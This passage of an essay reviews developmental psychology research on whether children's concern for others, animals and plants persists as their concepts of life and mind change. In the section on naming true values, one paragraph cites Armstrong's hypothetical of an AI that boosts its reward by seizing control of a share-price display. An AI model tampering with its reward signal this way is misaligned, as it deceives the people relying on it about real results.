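These reliabilities are realistic. For instance, the empathy questionnaire that Eisenberg and colleagues used from ages 9 to 14 had reliabilities between 0.60 and 0.78. With an observed correlation of 0.35, one measure accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other, and the correction raises this to 29%. A weak correlation between preschool and adulthood is therefore not good evidence that children lost their early concern.

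The correction also widens the confidence interval. In a sample of 32, the interval around 0.35 runs from about 0 to 0.62 before correction and from about 0 to 0.96 after it, so the underlying disposition could be almost perfectly stable or hardly stable at all.

Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether sympathy could explain the link between early sharing and later helpfulness. In most of their analyses, sharing no longer predicted adult helpfulness once they controlled for sympathy at ages 15–18. A stricter test of this explanation was clearly significant in only one case. Participants also rated their own sympathy and helpfulness, so a wish to look kind could have inflated the link between the two.

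In a 2017 talk, *Antecedents, Correlates, and Sequelae of Children's Empathy-related and Prosocial Responding*, Eisenberg described follow-ups to the age of 31–32. Preschool sharing still predicted how helpful participants said they were at ages 27 to 32, and how sympathetic their friends found them in their twenties and thirties. The friends' ratings are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how participants like to see themselves, although participants chose which friends would rate them.

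The study gives moderate support to the view that differences between children in their concern for others last into adulthood. It provides much weaker evidence about why they last. Nobody measured the participants' concepts of life or mind, so we can't compare their concern just before and just after a conceptual change. Studies that measure both children's understanding of false beliefs and their care for others come closer to allowing that comparison. Because the tests changed, the study also can't show whether the group as a whole became more or less caring.

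Relearning remains a serious possibility because most children keep the same parents throughout childhood, and those parents can teach a value again. Eisenberg reports that friends rated participants as more sympathetic at ages 25–32 if, during the participants' childhood and adolescence, their mothers had described themselves as warm and as using reasoning in discipline. Most of these links remained when the researchers controlled for early empathy or sympathy. This suggests that parents did more than respond to children who were already kind, although shared genes may also contribute to the links.

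Regeneration would produce much the same pattern if some children inherit stronger responses to distress, and twin studies do point to a genetic contribution. Insulation is just as plausible, since a person can respond to a friend's tears at any age without a theory of biology or mind. Children who shared more at four and five also referred more to other people's needs when they reasoned about moral dilemmas, but early sharing generally did not predict the level of their moral reasoning later. This result fits regeneration and insulation slightly better than persistence, because the children's concern seems to have lasted without much connection to the moral concepts they acquired. Replacement could also produce the pattern, since a man who shared his toys at four out of sympathy might be helpful at thirty because he values being a decent person, and he would score high at both ages.

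### Naming the true value afterwards

Even in a perfect study, researchers would have to decide which later value counts as the same as the earlier one. Stuart Armstrong argues that people tend to decide this in hindsight, by calling whatever survived their "true values". He suggests that before modern contraception, people seemed to value having children and enjoying sex as a bundle. Contraception let them enjoy sex without having children, and many now see this as consistent with what people had wanted before. Some still disagree, and Armstrong expects that a survey taken before contraception would have found mixed opinions. Anyone claiming that the true values survived would have to interpret the answers in a way that others could dispute.

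Armstrong compares this to an AI system that runs a company and receives reward when the share price rises. While the system is weak, it can get reward only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes control of the price display instead. Its reward function is the same, but a higher displayed price no longer means that the company is more valuable.

Alex Turner replied that they were using the word "values" differently. In Turner's view, people have desires shaped by various kinds of past reward, and contraception did not reveal that one of these had been the real goal all along. Turner does not think people have a reward function that they are trying to satisfy. This view implies that a value has survived if the same learned disposition is still there and still influences what the person does.

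Turner's account makes the question easier to answer. I think contraception is a weak example of conceptual change, because people already knew that sex and children were different things. Contraception mainly changed what they could do. A four-year-old's kindness to living things is a harder case for Turner, since there may be no fact about whether the child values life or activity.

Researchers can partly answer Armstrong by recording children's reactions before the conceptual change and deciding in advance what will count as the same value. They could test whether a four-year-old who says the sun is alive gets upset when someone pretends to hurt it, and compare this with her reaction to a dog being hurt. If she is upset only about the dog, she already cares about something narrower than what she calls living things. If her reactions are vague or inconsistent, several later values may fit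 them equally well, and even careful measurement at twelve will not show which one she had at four.

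## The concept of life and concern for animals and plants

Adults often tell children to be kind to living things, and what children mean by "living thing" changes considerably between about four and ten. Kindness to living things should therefore be a clear case of a value that has to survive a change of ontology in childhood. Psychologists have studied children's concept of life and their concern for living things in detail, but mostly in separate experiments with different children.

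### From agents to living bodies

In 1929 Jean Piaget described childhood animism, the tendency of young children to say that objects such as the sun or a bicycle are alive. Later interviews suggested that children first count anything active or moving as alive, then only things that move by themselves, and finally only animals, or animals and plants. Johnson and Carey cite a sample of 500 children in which four-year-olds correctly said that 57% of inanimate objects were not alive, and ten-year-olds said so of 82%.

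Carey and colleagues report that preschoolers also have a different idea of death. They often say that a dead person has gone away or is living on under the ground. They know about some organs but give each a single job, such as the heart being for beating, and do not see how the organs work together to keep a person alive.

Children next build a theory in which food, air and water keep a body working. The psychologists Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano named it vitalist biology. Carey and colleagues describe it as universal across cultures, although the children they mention spoke English, French or Japanese.

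The parts of the theory seem to develop together. Children who give mature answers about organs also tend to give mature answers about death. In the training study described earlier, experimenters taught 82 six-year-olds how the organs work together, without using the words "alive" or "dead". The children still improved on questions about what is alive and what death is. To show whether a value follows a concept, an experiment would need to change the concept and then check whether the value changed with it. This study comes close to the first step but omits the second, because its later tests covered biology and animal facts, not how the children treated animals or plants.

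Carey's experiments from 1985 suggest that the concept of a person changes too. She told children that people have something inside them called an omentum, a word the children didn't know, and asked what else has one. About 75% of the time, four-year-olds said dogs have one. When she instead introduced a new body part as something dogs have, four-year-olds extended it to people less than 20% of the time. Ten-year-olds were as willing to extend a body part from dogs to people as from people to dogs. Carey concludes that young children take people as the model for all animals, while older children see people as one animal among many.

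A less dramatic explanation is that young children may know far more about people than about dogs, and so find people a better basis for guessing. If so, children who grow up around many animals might answer differently, and human-centred reasoning would be a result of limited experience rather than a stage that every child goes through.

### Facts without the theory

The psychologists Frank Keil and Ken Springer defend the enrichment view for biology. This view is hard to test in ordinary children because those who know more facts also tend to have the more mature theory. Johnson and Carey therefore studied ten people with Williams syndrome. The original paper gives their ages as 10 to 32, though later summaries describe them as adults.

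The study matched each participant with a typically developing child who had a similar vocabulary score. These children were just under ten on average. A third group consisted of nine six-year-olds. Everyone did two sets of tasks. The first set included naming animals and saying which of them breathe, and a person could do well on it by collecting facts. On Carey's analysis, the second set required the new theory. It included questions about life and death, and about whether a raccoon becomes a skunk if a doctor operates on it to make it look like one.

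| Measure | Williams syndrome | Matched children | Six-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals named | 14.4 | 14.8 | 8.0 |
| Familiar bodily properties extended to other animals | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| Inanimate objects judged not alive | 53% | 86% | 83% |
| Participants who extended a new body part from dogs to people | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| Performances at the level of the new theory, across the second set | 15% | 55% | 23% |

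The participants with Williams syndrome did as well as their matches on the factual tasks, but only about as well as the six-year-olds, or worse, on the second set. None reached the level of the new theory on more than two of the seven measures. Harder question formats can't easily explain this gap, since several tasks in the two sets used the same format. Johnson and Carey accept that another difference between the sets, such as how abstract the ideas are, might explain it. With only ten participants, the study is better evidence that people can know the facts without having the theory than of how often this happens.

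The matched children, who were almost ten, reached the level of the new theory only 55% of the time. Johnson and Carey had screened 72 children from the schools and camps near universities where they usually worked, and half of the children had vocabulary scores well above average. They concluded that published studies, which drew on similar children, had probably placed the change in biology at somewhat too young an age. Many children may still be going through it at ten.

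### Animals stay alive in every theory

In *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, Zaitchik and Solomon asked 24 patients, 20 healthy older people and 20 young adults whether each of 20 things was alive. Among the patients, 71% said that at least one inanimate thing was alive, compared with 30% of the healthy older people and 5% of the young adults. Half of the patients said that artefacts such as lamps or cars were alive, but nobody in the other two groups did. Movement and activity strongly affected the answers, with 63% of the patients saying that fire was alive but only 4% saying that a table was.

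Zaitchik and Solomon suggest that people have an innate tendency to see active things as agents, and that this tendency outlasts the biology they learn later. But people who give animist answers may still know that biology. Carey and colleagues describe a follow-up in which healthy older people gave animist answers but did as well as young adults on questions about death and the organs. They seem to have kept the biological theory but had trouble suppressing the earlier animist answer, much as college students do when they have to answer quickly.

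No participant, however ill, denied that an animal was alive. Preschoolers, biologists and people with dementia may disagree about whether the sun or an oak is alive, but they all agree that a dog is. Animals are therefore easy to find in both the old model and the new one, like the right-hand end of de Blanc's corridor, and the change in the concept of life threatens concern for animals much less than it first appears to.

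A child who calls the sun alive also seems to infer little from that. The six-year-olds in Johnson and Carey's study called 17% of inanimate objects alive, but they never said that the sun, a computer or a doll breathes, hears, has a heart or has babies. A child who doesn't think the sun can hear probably doesn't worry about hurting it. If so, the rule about kindness to living things never led the child to be kind to everything they called alive.

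### Choosing between people and animals

Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, recruited 622 people for two studies and analysed the answers of 554, including 268 children. In the first study, 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults imagined two sinking boats and chose which one to save. One boat held people and the other held dogs or pigs, in numbers from 1 to 100. Participants could also say they couldn't decide.

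When one boat held a person and the other a dog, 35% of the children saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85% saved the person and 8% the dog. The children valued pigs less than dogs. Given one person and one pig, 57% saved the person and 18% the pig, but most still saved ten pigs over one person. Given one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the person. Wilks et al. write in their abstract that almost all adults would save one person over 100 dogs or pigs, which overstates the result for dogs.

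Children might have been naming the animals they liked best without thinking that this was right. In the second study, the researchers therefore asked 61 children aged seven to nine and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. Children and adults differed about as much as before. The children were also not simply picking the fuller boat, because the pattern remained when the researchers left out those who seemed to do this in control questions, such as a choice between one person and ten plates.

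The first study gives no sign that beliefs about minds explain why children value dogs more than adults do. Participants rated how smart people, dogs and pigs are, and how much each can feel pain, sadness and fear. Children and adults gave similar ratings, placing people above dogs and dogs above pigs by similar amounts. However, the four-point scale is coarse, and "a lot" of pain may not mean the same to a six-year-old as to an adult.

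Children might still agree with adults about how intelligent animals are but think intelligence matters less. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children were six to ten years old. Speciesism here means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species.

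The researchers told a story in which magical snow had fallen long ago and altered the minds of some people and some monkeys. Their descendants were either "really smart", able to talk, solve hard puzzles and plan for the future, or "less smart" and unable to do any of these things. Smart people and smart monkeys were exactly equal in intelligence, as were less smart people and less smart monkeys. All could feel pain and emotion equally and could survive on their own. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. In the table, −1 would mean that everyone saved the person and +1 that everyone saved the monkey.

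| Person and monkey | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person, less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Both smart | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Both less smart | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less smart person, smart monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Smart person, monkey smarter than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

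When the person and the monkey were equally intelligent, adults in both countries clearly favoured the person, while children favoured the person much less or not at all. Children and adults differed significantly in every row for both countries, except when US participants chose between a less smart person and a smart monkey. Caviola and colleagues conclude that children are less speciesist than adults, and mention a similar age difference in Poland.

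An average near zero can be misleading, though. The figures for the first row imply that 28 of the US children saved the monkey, 21 saved the person and 9 couldn't decide, which is close to what random choices would produce. The US children also had no significant preference for the smarter of two people or the smarter of two monkeys, so some of them may not have been using the information in the story. The Spanish results are more convincing because those children did prefer the smarter individual within each species, as adults did, and still favoured people less than adults did.

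The Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys. Children and adults did not differ significantly in any of these four dilemmas. The adults split almost evenly between one less smart person and five less smart monkeys. Evidently, not all adults think that a human life outweighs any number of animals, and the gap between the age groups depends on how researchers set up the choice.

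### What children's concern depends on

Two people can rank animals in the same order for different reasons. In *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives*, Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza (2021) asked 241 English schoolchildren aged 6 to 10 and 152 adults to imagine that 19 kinds of animal, including humans, were fatally ill, and to choose the order in which they would give them medicine. Participants also rated the animals on qualities such as intelligence, beauty, harmfulness and capacity for pain.

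The rankings were similar at all ages, with mammals near the top and most invertebrates near the bottom. The youngest children put the dog first, while older children and adults put humans first. The youngest also ranked worms and butterflies much higher than the others did.

The reasons seem to have changed more than the order. Children aged six to eight favoured animals they found attractive, harmless and similar to humans. Older children gave little weight to harmlessness but favoured animals they thought would taste good, perhaps because they had begun to value animals for their usefulness. For adults, similarity to humans mostly meant being intelligent and able to feel pain. The correlation between an animal's place in the order and its perceived capacity for pain was 0.69 in adults, −0.03 in the younger children and −0.34 in the older ones.

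These correlations are rough because they compare the average ratings of only 18 animals. The wording of the pain question may also have affected the results. It asked how much an animal would feel if someone hit, kicked or stepped on it, and children tended to say that small animals would feel more, which is sensible if the question is about being stepped on. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that children start out caring about suffering in general and keep caring about the same thing as they learn more biology.

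Personal contact with animals also seems to matter. Wilks et al. combined each participant's choices into a score from about −15 (always favouring the animals) to 15 (always favouring the people). On the dilemmas about dogs, children who regularly spent time with dogs scored −2.3, and other children scored 2.4. The smaller second study found a difference in the same direction, but it was not quite significant. Dog owners' children may also hear more at home about how much animals matter.

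### Biology, social learning and age

Speciesism seems to increase some time after the age of nine. *The development of speciesism* (McGuire et al., 2022) compared 479 people aged 9 to 11, 18 to 21 and 29 to 59. The children were less speciesist than both older groups. They were also less likely to class farm animals as food rather than pets, thought farm animals should be treated better, and found eating meat less acceptable.

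Later work by McGuire and others found that teenagers gave more weight to species than adults did, but did not consider eating meat any more justified. The animal advocacy research group Faunalytics summarises this work in *Adolescents Are More Speciesist Than Adults*. The researchers suggest that teenagers learn more about how food is produced while they still care about animals, and that some ease the conflict by caring less. In SPSP's *children less likely than adults to see farm animals as food*, McGuire adds that teenagers gain more control over what they eat.

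A fall in adolescence followed by a partial recovery would resemble the dip expected from relearning. But most children begin to build a vitalist biology years earlier, so the new biology is unlikely to be the cause. Wilks et al. found no significant change in children's choices between ages five and nine, when much of this biology develops. The correlation with age was 0.12 for dogs and 0.04 for pigs.

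As children learn biology, they also learn that people are one animal among many. If moral concern simply followed this concept, the gap between concern for humans and concern for animals should be smaller in older people, but in these experiments it was larger. Wilks et al. think that adolescents instead pick up the view that humans are special from society, as they become aware of how people use animals. They point out that some cultures eat dogs and others treat cows as holy, which biology alone would not explain.

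This reading seems more plausible than a biological one, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of these experiments measured what the participants had learned from other people. Adolescents might come to favour humans because their friendships deepen, or because they better understand what a person's death does to a family. Some of the change may also begin before adolescence. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which five-year-olds placed more animals at the centre of their circle of concern, while ten-year-olds placed more humans there. Because many children take longer to learn the biology than researchers once thought, the two changes may overlap more than the usually cited ages imply.

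Older adults in both of Wilks et al.'s studies favoured people over dogs more than younger adults did. They might have become more speciesist with age, or they might have grown up when people thought less about animal welfare. Either explanation could also apply to the gap between children and adults. Other differences between the groups, such as diet, also complicate the comparison. In a German survey described in Faunalytics' *More Evidence That Children Think Differently Than Adults About Animals*, 84% of the children but only 58% of the adults over 30 were omnivores.

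Nearly all of this research comes from Western countries, and the children in Wilks et al.'s studies came mostly from cities. Many city children know animals as pets and picture-book characters and have never seen one slaughtered. Children who help raise animals for meat might favour people much earlier. If so, the late change would reflect when Western families let children learn where meat comes from.

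Insulation fits the basic concern for animals best. Young children respond to an animal's looks, its harmlessness and perhaps their friendship with it, as with a dog, and none of these depends on a theory of how bodies work. Regeneration is hard to rule out, because very young children already find animals attractive, and this attraction could keep producing concern whatever they believe about biology. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza cite experiments in which one- to three-year-olds were more interested in live animals than in toys, and three-year-olds looked more at dogs and cats with exaggerated baby-like features.

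The changes after early childhood look more like partial replacement, since adults still value animals but seem to do so for different reasons. This counts against the argument's second premise, that children hold the same values after the change as before it. We can't judge how strongly from the dilemmas, because they measure only how much animals matter compared with people. A girl who would save the dog at six and the person at sixteen may love dogs as much as she did before but care more about people.

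### Plants as a separate test

Plants are a better test of persistence than animals because children actually reclassify plants as living things. None of the dilemmas described above included a plant, but there is reason to expect that concern would not automatically follow the reclassification, because plants seem to remain marginal members of the category. The ten-year-olds in Johnson and Carey's study attributed an average of only 1.5 of four properties (breathing, hearing, having a heart and having babies) to trees. When Zaitchik and Solomon asked healthy adults for examples of living things, nearly all named an animal and 75% named a plant.

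The qualities that make animals seem worth saving would also give people little reason to save most plants. A six-year-old who cares about attractive, harmless creatures may already like flowers, and learning that flowers are alive doesn't change how they look. An adult who cares about intelligence and pain has little reason to worry about plants. Knowing that plants are alive does make a tree seem somewhat more like a person, since both grow and need water, but this similarity probably doesn't matter much to the child or the adult.

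Even if older children object more to harming trees, researchers would have to find out why. A boy who won't break a branch may be thinking of the tree as a living thing, which would suggest that his values persisted if nobody had taught him to protect trees. If he is worried about a nest in the branches, he is still concerned about animals. If he is repeating what his teacher said about looking after plants, he has learned a new rule or relearned an old one. The lessons on organs that the 82 six-year-olds received would suit the experiment on plants outlined earlier. An experimenter could leave a wilting plant and a jug of water in the room before and after the lessons and see whether more children water it afterwards.

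## Understanding minds and caring about others

Children seem to rebuild their concept of the mind between about three and five, before most of them rethink what it means to be alive. The earlier change could affect their values more directly than the later one does. A child can be kind to a dog without knowing how its body works, but caring about people involves working out what they want and feel, so a new idea of how minds work might change what the child cares about.

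### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to explain behaviour by mental states such as wanting, seeing and believing. Much of the research concentrates on one part of it, understanding that a belief can be false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known test in 1983. The child hears about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The experimenter usually also asks where the chocolate really is or where Maxi put it, which helps to rule out forgetting.

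Four- and five-year-olds often answer correctly that Maxi will look in the cupboard, but three-year-olds typically say the drawer. Younger children make the same mistake with a crayon box that turns out to contain sweets. When the experimenter asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box, they tend to say sweets. They are just as likely to be wrong about what they themselves thought before they opened it.

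*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined the results of 178 studies. At 30 months, the youngest age in the main analysis, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right about half the time, and from 48 months they did better than chance. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, multiplied by 2.94 with each year of age. Even odds at 44 months therefore become 2.94 to 1 a year later, or about 75% correct.

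Some psychologists think that three-year-olds understand belief but find the task confusing. If so, easier versions should help the youngest children most. Wellman and colleagues found that several changes made the task easier, such as presenting the move as a trick on Maxi, or having the chocolate used up instead of left in the drawer. But each change roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer at every age, not just for the youngest. Doubling the odds also leaves children who start far below chance still below it. For example, a group that is right 20% of the time would be right 33% of the time.

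Children passed earlier in some countries than in others. The odds of a correct answer were 2.27 times as high in Australia as in the United States, and 1.48 times as high in the United States as in Japan. Language or upbringing may therefore affect when children reach the new understanding, but performance rose similarly with age in all the countries.

Wellman and colleagues see this as genuine conceptual change. On this view, younger children already have a simpler understanding of minds, which Rakoczy describes as one of perceptions and goals. They know that people can see and want different things, but not that someone can represent the world wrongly. Four-year-olds may not understand this either. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) discuss the possibility that they pass false-belief tasks by using a simple rule of thumb, which would help explain some puzzling results from control tasks in which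 the character's belief is true.

The change, if it is real, seems less drastic than the split between weight and density, because children keep their concepts of wanting and seeing and add a concept of belief. A value such as "help people get what they want" makes sense before and after the change, although the child may get better at telling what people want.

### Whether infants already understand beliefs

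If infants already understood false beliefs, children's concept of the mind might change too little to test whether their care for others survives conceptual change. Several experiments since 2005 have seemed to show that children understand false beliefs long before age four.

*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a study in which Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor searching for a toy that had moved while she was away. The infants looked longer when she searched in the toy's new place than when she searched where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon took the longer looks as a sign of surprise and concluded that the infants expected her to act on her belief.

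In a 2007 eye-tracking experiment by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, two-year-olds watched a film of a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet hid a ball in one of the boxes while she watched, and she then reached through the window above it. In the final scene, the puppet took the ball away while she was looking elsewhere. Most of the 20 children in the analysis looked towards the window above the box where she should have expected to find the ball.

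Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the experiment with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Two of the original experimenters took part. Only 22 of the 49 children in the main analysis looked first to the correct side, about as many as expected by chance.

To be included in that analysis, a child had to predict the woman's action correctly in an earlier scene, when she knew where the ball was. Of the 90 children who met the other conditions, only 49 did. The film apparently doesn't lead children of this age to predict what the woman will do, whatever she believes. Kampis and colleagues therefore conclude that the film can't show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

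Other attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce it with 48 two- and three-year-olds and again with 78 children aged about two. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* describes a series of attempts by Kulke and colleagues, two of which reproduced the result for children with one version of the film but not with the other. The children in Copenhagen and Budapest tended to look longer at the right-hand window, which was correct in one version and wrong in the other, so a preference for one side could produce that pattern.

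ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies in many laboratories at once, studied theory of mind in its second project. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, list that project among three whose results were null or the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

There is still some evidence that young children are sensitive to others' beliefs. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers judged characters by whether they meant to help, even when the help failed because the character had a false belief about a toy's location. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, nine-month-olds' pupils widened more when an object turned up where it really was than when it turned up where someone else mistakenly believed it to be. This suggests that the infants had adopted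 the other person's belief as their own expectation.

An infant who does that has not understood that the belief is false. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, some researchers think that infants can follow another person's point of view from six months but do not yet contrast it with their own. Others suggest that infants keep track of beliefs in a more limited way than older children do, or know only that people go where they last saw something. All of these views are compatible with a real change at around four, and they make it likely that the change builds on abilities children already have.

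### Comforting and helping before the change

Children care about other people well before they can pass a false-belief task. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* notes that newborns cry when they hear another baby cry. Experiments have shown that infants can distinguish recordings of their own cries from those of others, which counts against the psychoanalysts' view that newborns cry because they cannot tell another baby's distress from their own. This suggests that newborns have an innate response to distress.

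Psychologists disagree about when this response becomes concern for the other person. *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* reports the common view that concern appears at around 18 months and that comforting develops over the second year, once children can tell themselves apart from others. More recently, Maayan Davidov and colleagues detected concern for people in distress at three months, and *Early empathy development*, a study in Uganda and the UK, found concern at nine months in both countries, along with a few cases of comforting. Even the latest of these ages is two years before most children understand false beliefs.

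For *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* (2023), Paz, Davidov and colleagues visited 151 Israeli children at home at 18 months and again at 36 months. In one task, which followed a method Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello used in 2006, the experimenter pretended to drop a pen by accident near the child. She looked at it, said "my pen" a few times and strained to reach it without seeming upset. She avoided eye contact throughout. About half of the 18-month-olds brought her the pen. In other tasks, the children could comfort their mother or the experimenter when she pretended to be distressed, or share a snack with the experimenter when she was sad.

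Children who helped, comforted or shared more at 18 months tended to do so at 36 months too, though the links were modest. Some of the links were between one kind of behaviour at 18 months and another at 36 months, which suggests a general disposition to be kind. Most children don't yet pass false-belief tasks at 36 months, so the study provides a baseline from before their understanding of minds changes at four. If differences between children were also only modestly stable across that change, the change need not be the cause.

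### Whether infants prefer helpers

Other research suggested that infants also judge how people treat one another. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character trying to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two who pushed, most infants reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that a moral sense appears in the first year of life.

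The result has been hard to reproduce. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) took detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* reports two attempts to repeat a later study by Hamlin and Wynn, in which 75% of infants had preferred helpers. In the repeat attempts, 62.5% and 50% did.

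The largest test was the fourth ManyBabies project, in which 37 laboratories used the hill scene. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference is weaker or develops later than earlier studies suggested, or doesn't exist. McMillan and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether the problem is the idea, the method or something else, such as the effects of the pandemic.

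However, in a newer experiment in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), 11-month-olds looked more at a character who had helped than at one who had hindered. The scene involved a ball rather than a hill, and looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. Infants may therefore have some preference for helpers, but the hill scene is no longer good evidence of it.

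An infant could prefer helpers because they seem likely to be good companions, without caring what happens to the climber. Toddlers who bring a stranger her pen or try to comfort their mother provide more direct evidence that children care about others, and the failed replications of the infant studies don't affect that evidence.

### Care after the change

*Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with a better theory of mind tended to be more helpful, cooperative and comforting, but the correlation was only 0.19, so one measure accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other. If the measures had the reliabilities assumed in the earlier worked example (0.7 and 0.6), the correlation between the underlying traits would be about 0.29, which is still fairly weak.

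A weak correlation is roughly what one would expect if care for others began before the concept of belief and did not depend on it. If children had to relearn their concern for others after acquiring the concept, those who had just acquired it should care less than children of the same age who had not, and the correlation around that time should be negative. Imuta and colleagues found a positive correlation both before and after the age of six, though it was slightly weaker before.

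This is only modest evidence against a loss. Older children may do better on both kinds of test, which could hide a temporary dip. Children who understand minds early may also have better language skills or parents who talk more about feelings. Imuta and colleagues found a similar correlation whether or not the theory-of-mind tests involved false beliefs, so it may have little to do with the concept of false belief.

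Some studies find that children who understand minds better are less generous. In *The Curious Relation between Theory of Mind and Sharing*, Cowell, Samek and colleagues (2015) tested 98 preschoolers and found that those who understood false beliefs shared less. A child who understands beliefs might realise that other people won't find out how much she kept. If so, she may never have shared for the other child's sake, or she may care as much as before but have a new reason to keep more.

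*A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* reports mixed results at later ages. When a stranger asked participants to do an extra task and made clear that they could refuse, children with a better theory of mind were more likely to help, but adolescents with a better theory of mind were less likely to. Understanding minds seems to give people better information about others without determining how they will use it.

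Longitudinal studies come closer to showing what happens to children's care for others as their understanding of minds changes. *Theory of mind and emotion understanding predict moral development in early childhood* describes 128 children who took tests of theory of mind and emotion understanding at three and a half and again at five and a half. At the second session, they also discussed stories in which one character's needs conflicted with another's. Children with a more advanced theory of mind referred more to psychological needs, while those who understood emotions better referred more to physical and material needs.

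This suggests that a better understanding of minds changes which needs a child notices. But the children did not discuss such dilemmas at three and a half, so the study can't show whether their concern had grown or shrunk, or whether they had only learned new words to express it.

Paz and colleagues mention a study that spans the change, in which helping at 18 months and comforting at 24 months did not predict sharing at five years. The study did not test whether early sharing predicted later sharing, so it may have found no link because it compared different kinds of behaviour. Other research they cite found some stability in helping, comforting and sharing between four and a half and six. Parents' ratings are also fairly consistent across early childhood, although parents who have decided that their child is kind may keep rating the child that way. Overall, the direct observations provide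 better evidence that care has some stability before and after the change than of what happens during it.

### New ways to help and to hurt

A three-year-old who is fond of Maxi expects him to go straight to the drawer, so she sees no need to help. A year or two later, she can tell that he is about to look in the wrong place and needs help, even though he isn't crying, hasn't asked for anything and doesn't know he needs it. Because she now understands false belief, her care can extend to people who are content but mistaken.

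The new concept can also make her help more accurate. If Maxi is tugging at a stuck cupboard door, a child who thinks only about what he is doing might open it for him, but a child who understands his mistake can lead him to the drawer instead. She can now distinguish helping him do what he is trying to do from getting him what he wants, which may have seemed the same to her before.

The contrast may be less sharp in practice, because even infants sometimes help adults who are mistaken. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) point out that in some of these experiments, an infant might help because the adult has a false belief or just because the adult doesn't know something. A toddler who notices that Maxi wasn't in the room may point to the drawer without knowing what he believes.

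Understanding beliefs makes some harms possible too. A child can now hide a classmate's lunch box and enjoy watching him search in the wrong place, or tell a lie to make someone believe it. But lies can also be kind, and *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* notes that children as young as three or four rate lies that help others more favourably than lies that harm them. A child who tells a kind lie has to put kindness before honesty, and that conflict hardly arises for someone who can't imagine changing what another person believes.

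The concept also gives children a new motive for helping. Once a girl knows that people form beliefs about her, she can share to seem generous. This motive could replace her earlier concern for others without changing how she behaves in public, so secret donations, like those in Eisenberg's long-term study, are a better test of what she cares about than sharing in front of a teacher.

### Insulation or persistence

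Insulation explains toddlers' comforting well, since they respond to a cry, a sad face or an outstretched arm. However, *The emergence of human prosociality* describes how someone can also become concerned by imagining what an absent person must be feeling. Knowing how someone feels isn't enough to produce concern, which also requires some goodwill towards that person. This suggests that a child uses her new theory of mind to work out what other people need, and an older goodwill makes those needs matter to her. If that goodwill extends to needs she couldn't identify without a theory of mind, persistence is a better description than insulation.

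The link between theory of mind and talk of psychological needs is consistent with values persisting as children's understanding of minds changes, but also with children relearning those values. Parents who often explain other people's thoughts may teach their children both what a false belief is and why hurt feelings matter. So far, there is good evidence that comforting is insulated from this conceptual change, but it is still unclear what happens to care that depends on understanding beliefs.

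Researchers could test these possibilities by giving children two kinds of opportunity to help while their concept of belief is changing. In one, an adult has visibly hurt her finger. In the other, a cheerful adult is about to open an empty box that she thinks contains her lunch. Insulation predicts that the children will keep helping the first adult but won't start helping the second without some further lesson. If their concern persists and extends to new cases, they should help the second adult as soon as they understand her mistake. Under regeneration, they might start helping her only after seeing a few mistaken people become upset.

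A training study also seems feasible. *Training children's theory of mind* (2016) combined 45 studies and experiments with 1,529 children and found that training improved their performance by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Those children were just over five on average, so a study of what happens to children's care for others as their understanding of minds changes would need younger children.

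Researchers would still need to rule out, as an explanation, the pleasure that many children take in correcting adults. They could do this by including mistakes that are better left uncorrected. A child who tells her friend where his chocolate is, but keeps quiet about his surprise party, is probably thinking about what is good for him.

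## Moral judgement as it moves from outcomes to intentions

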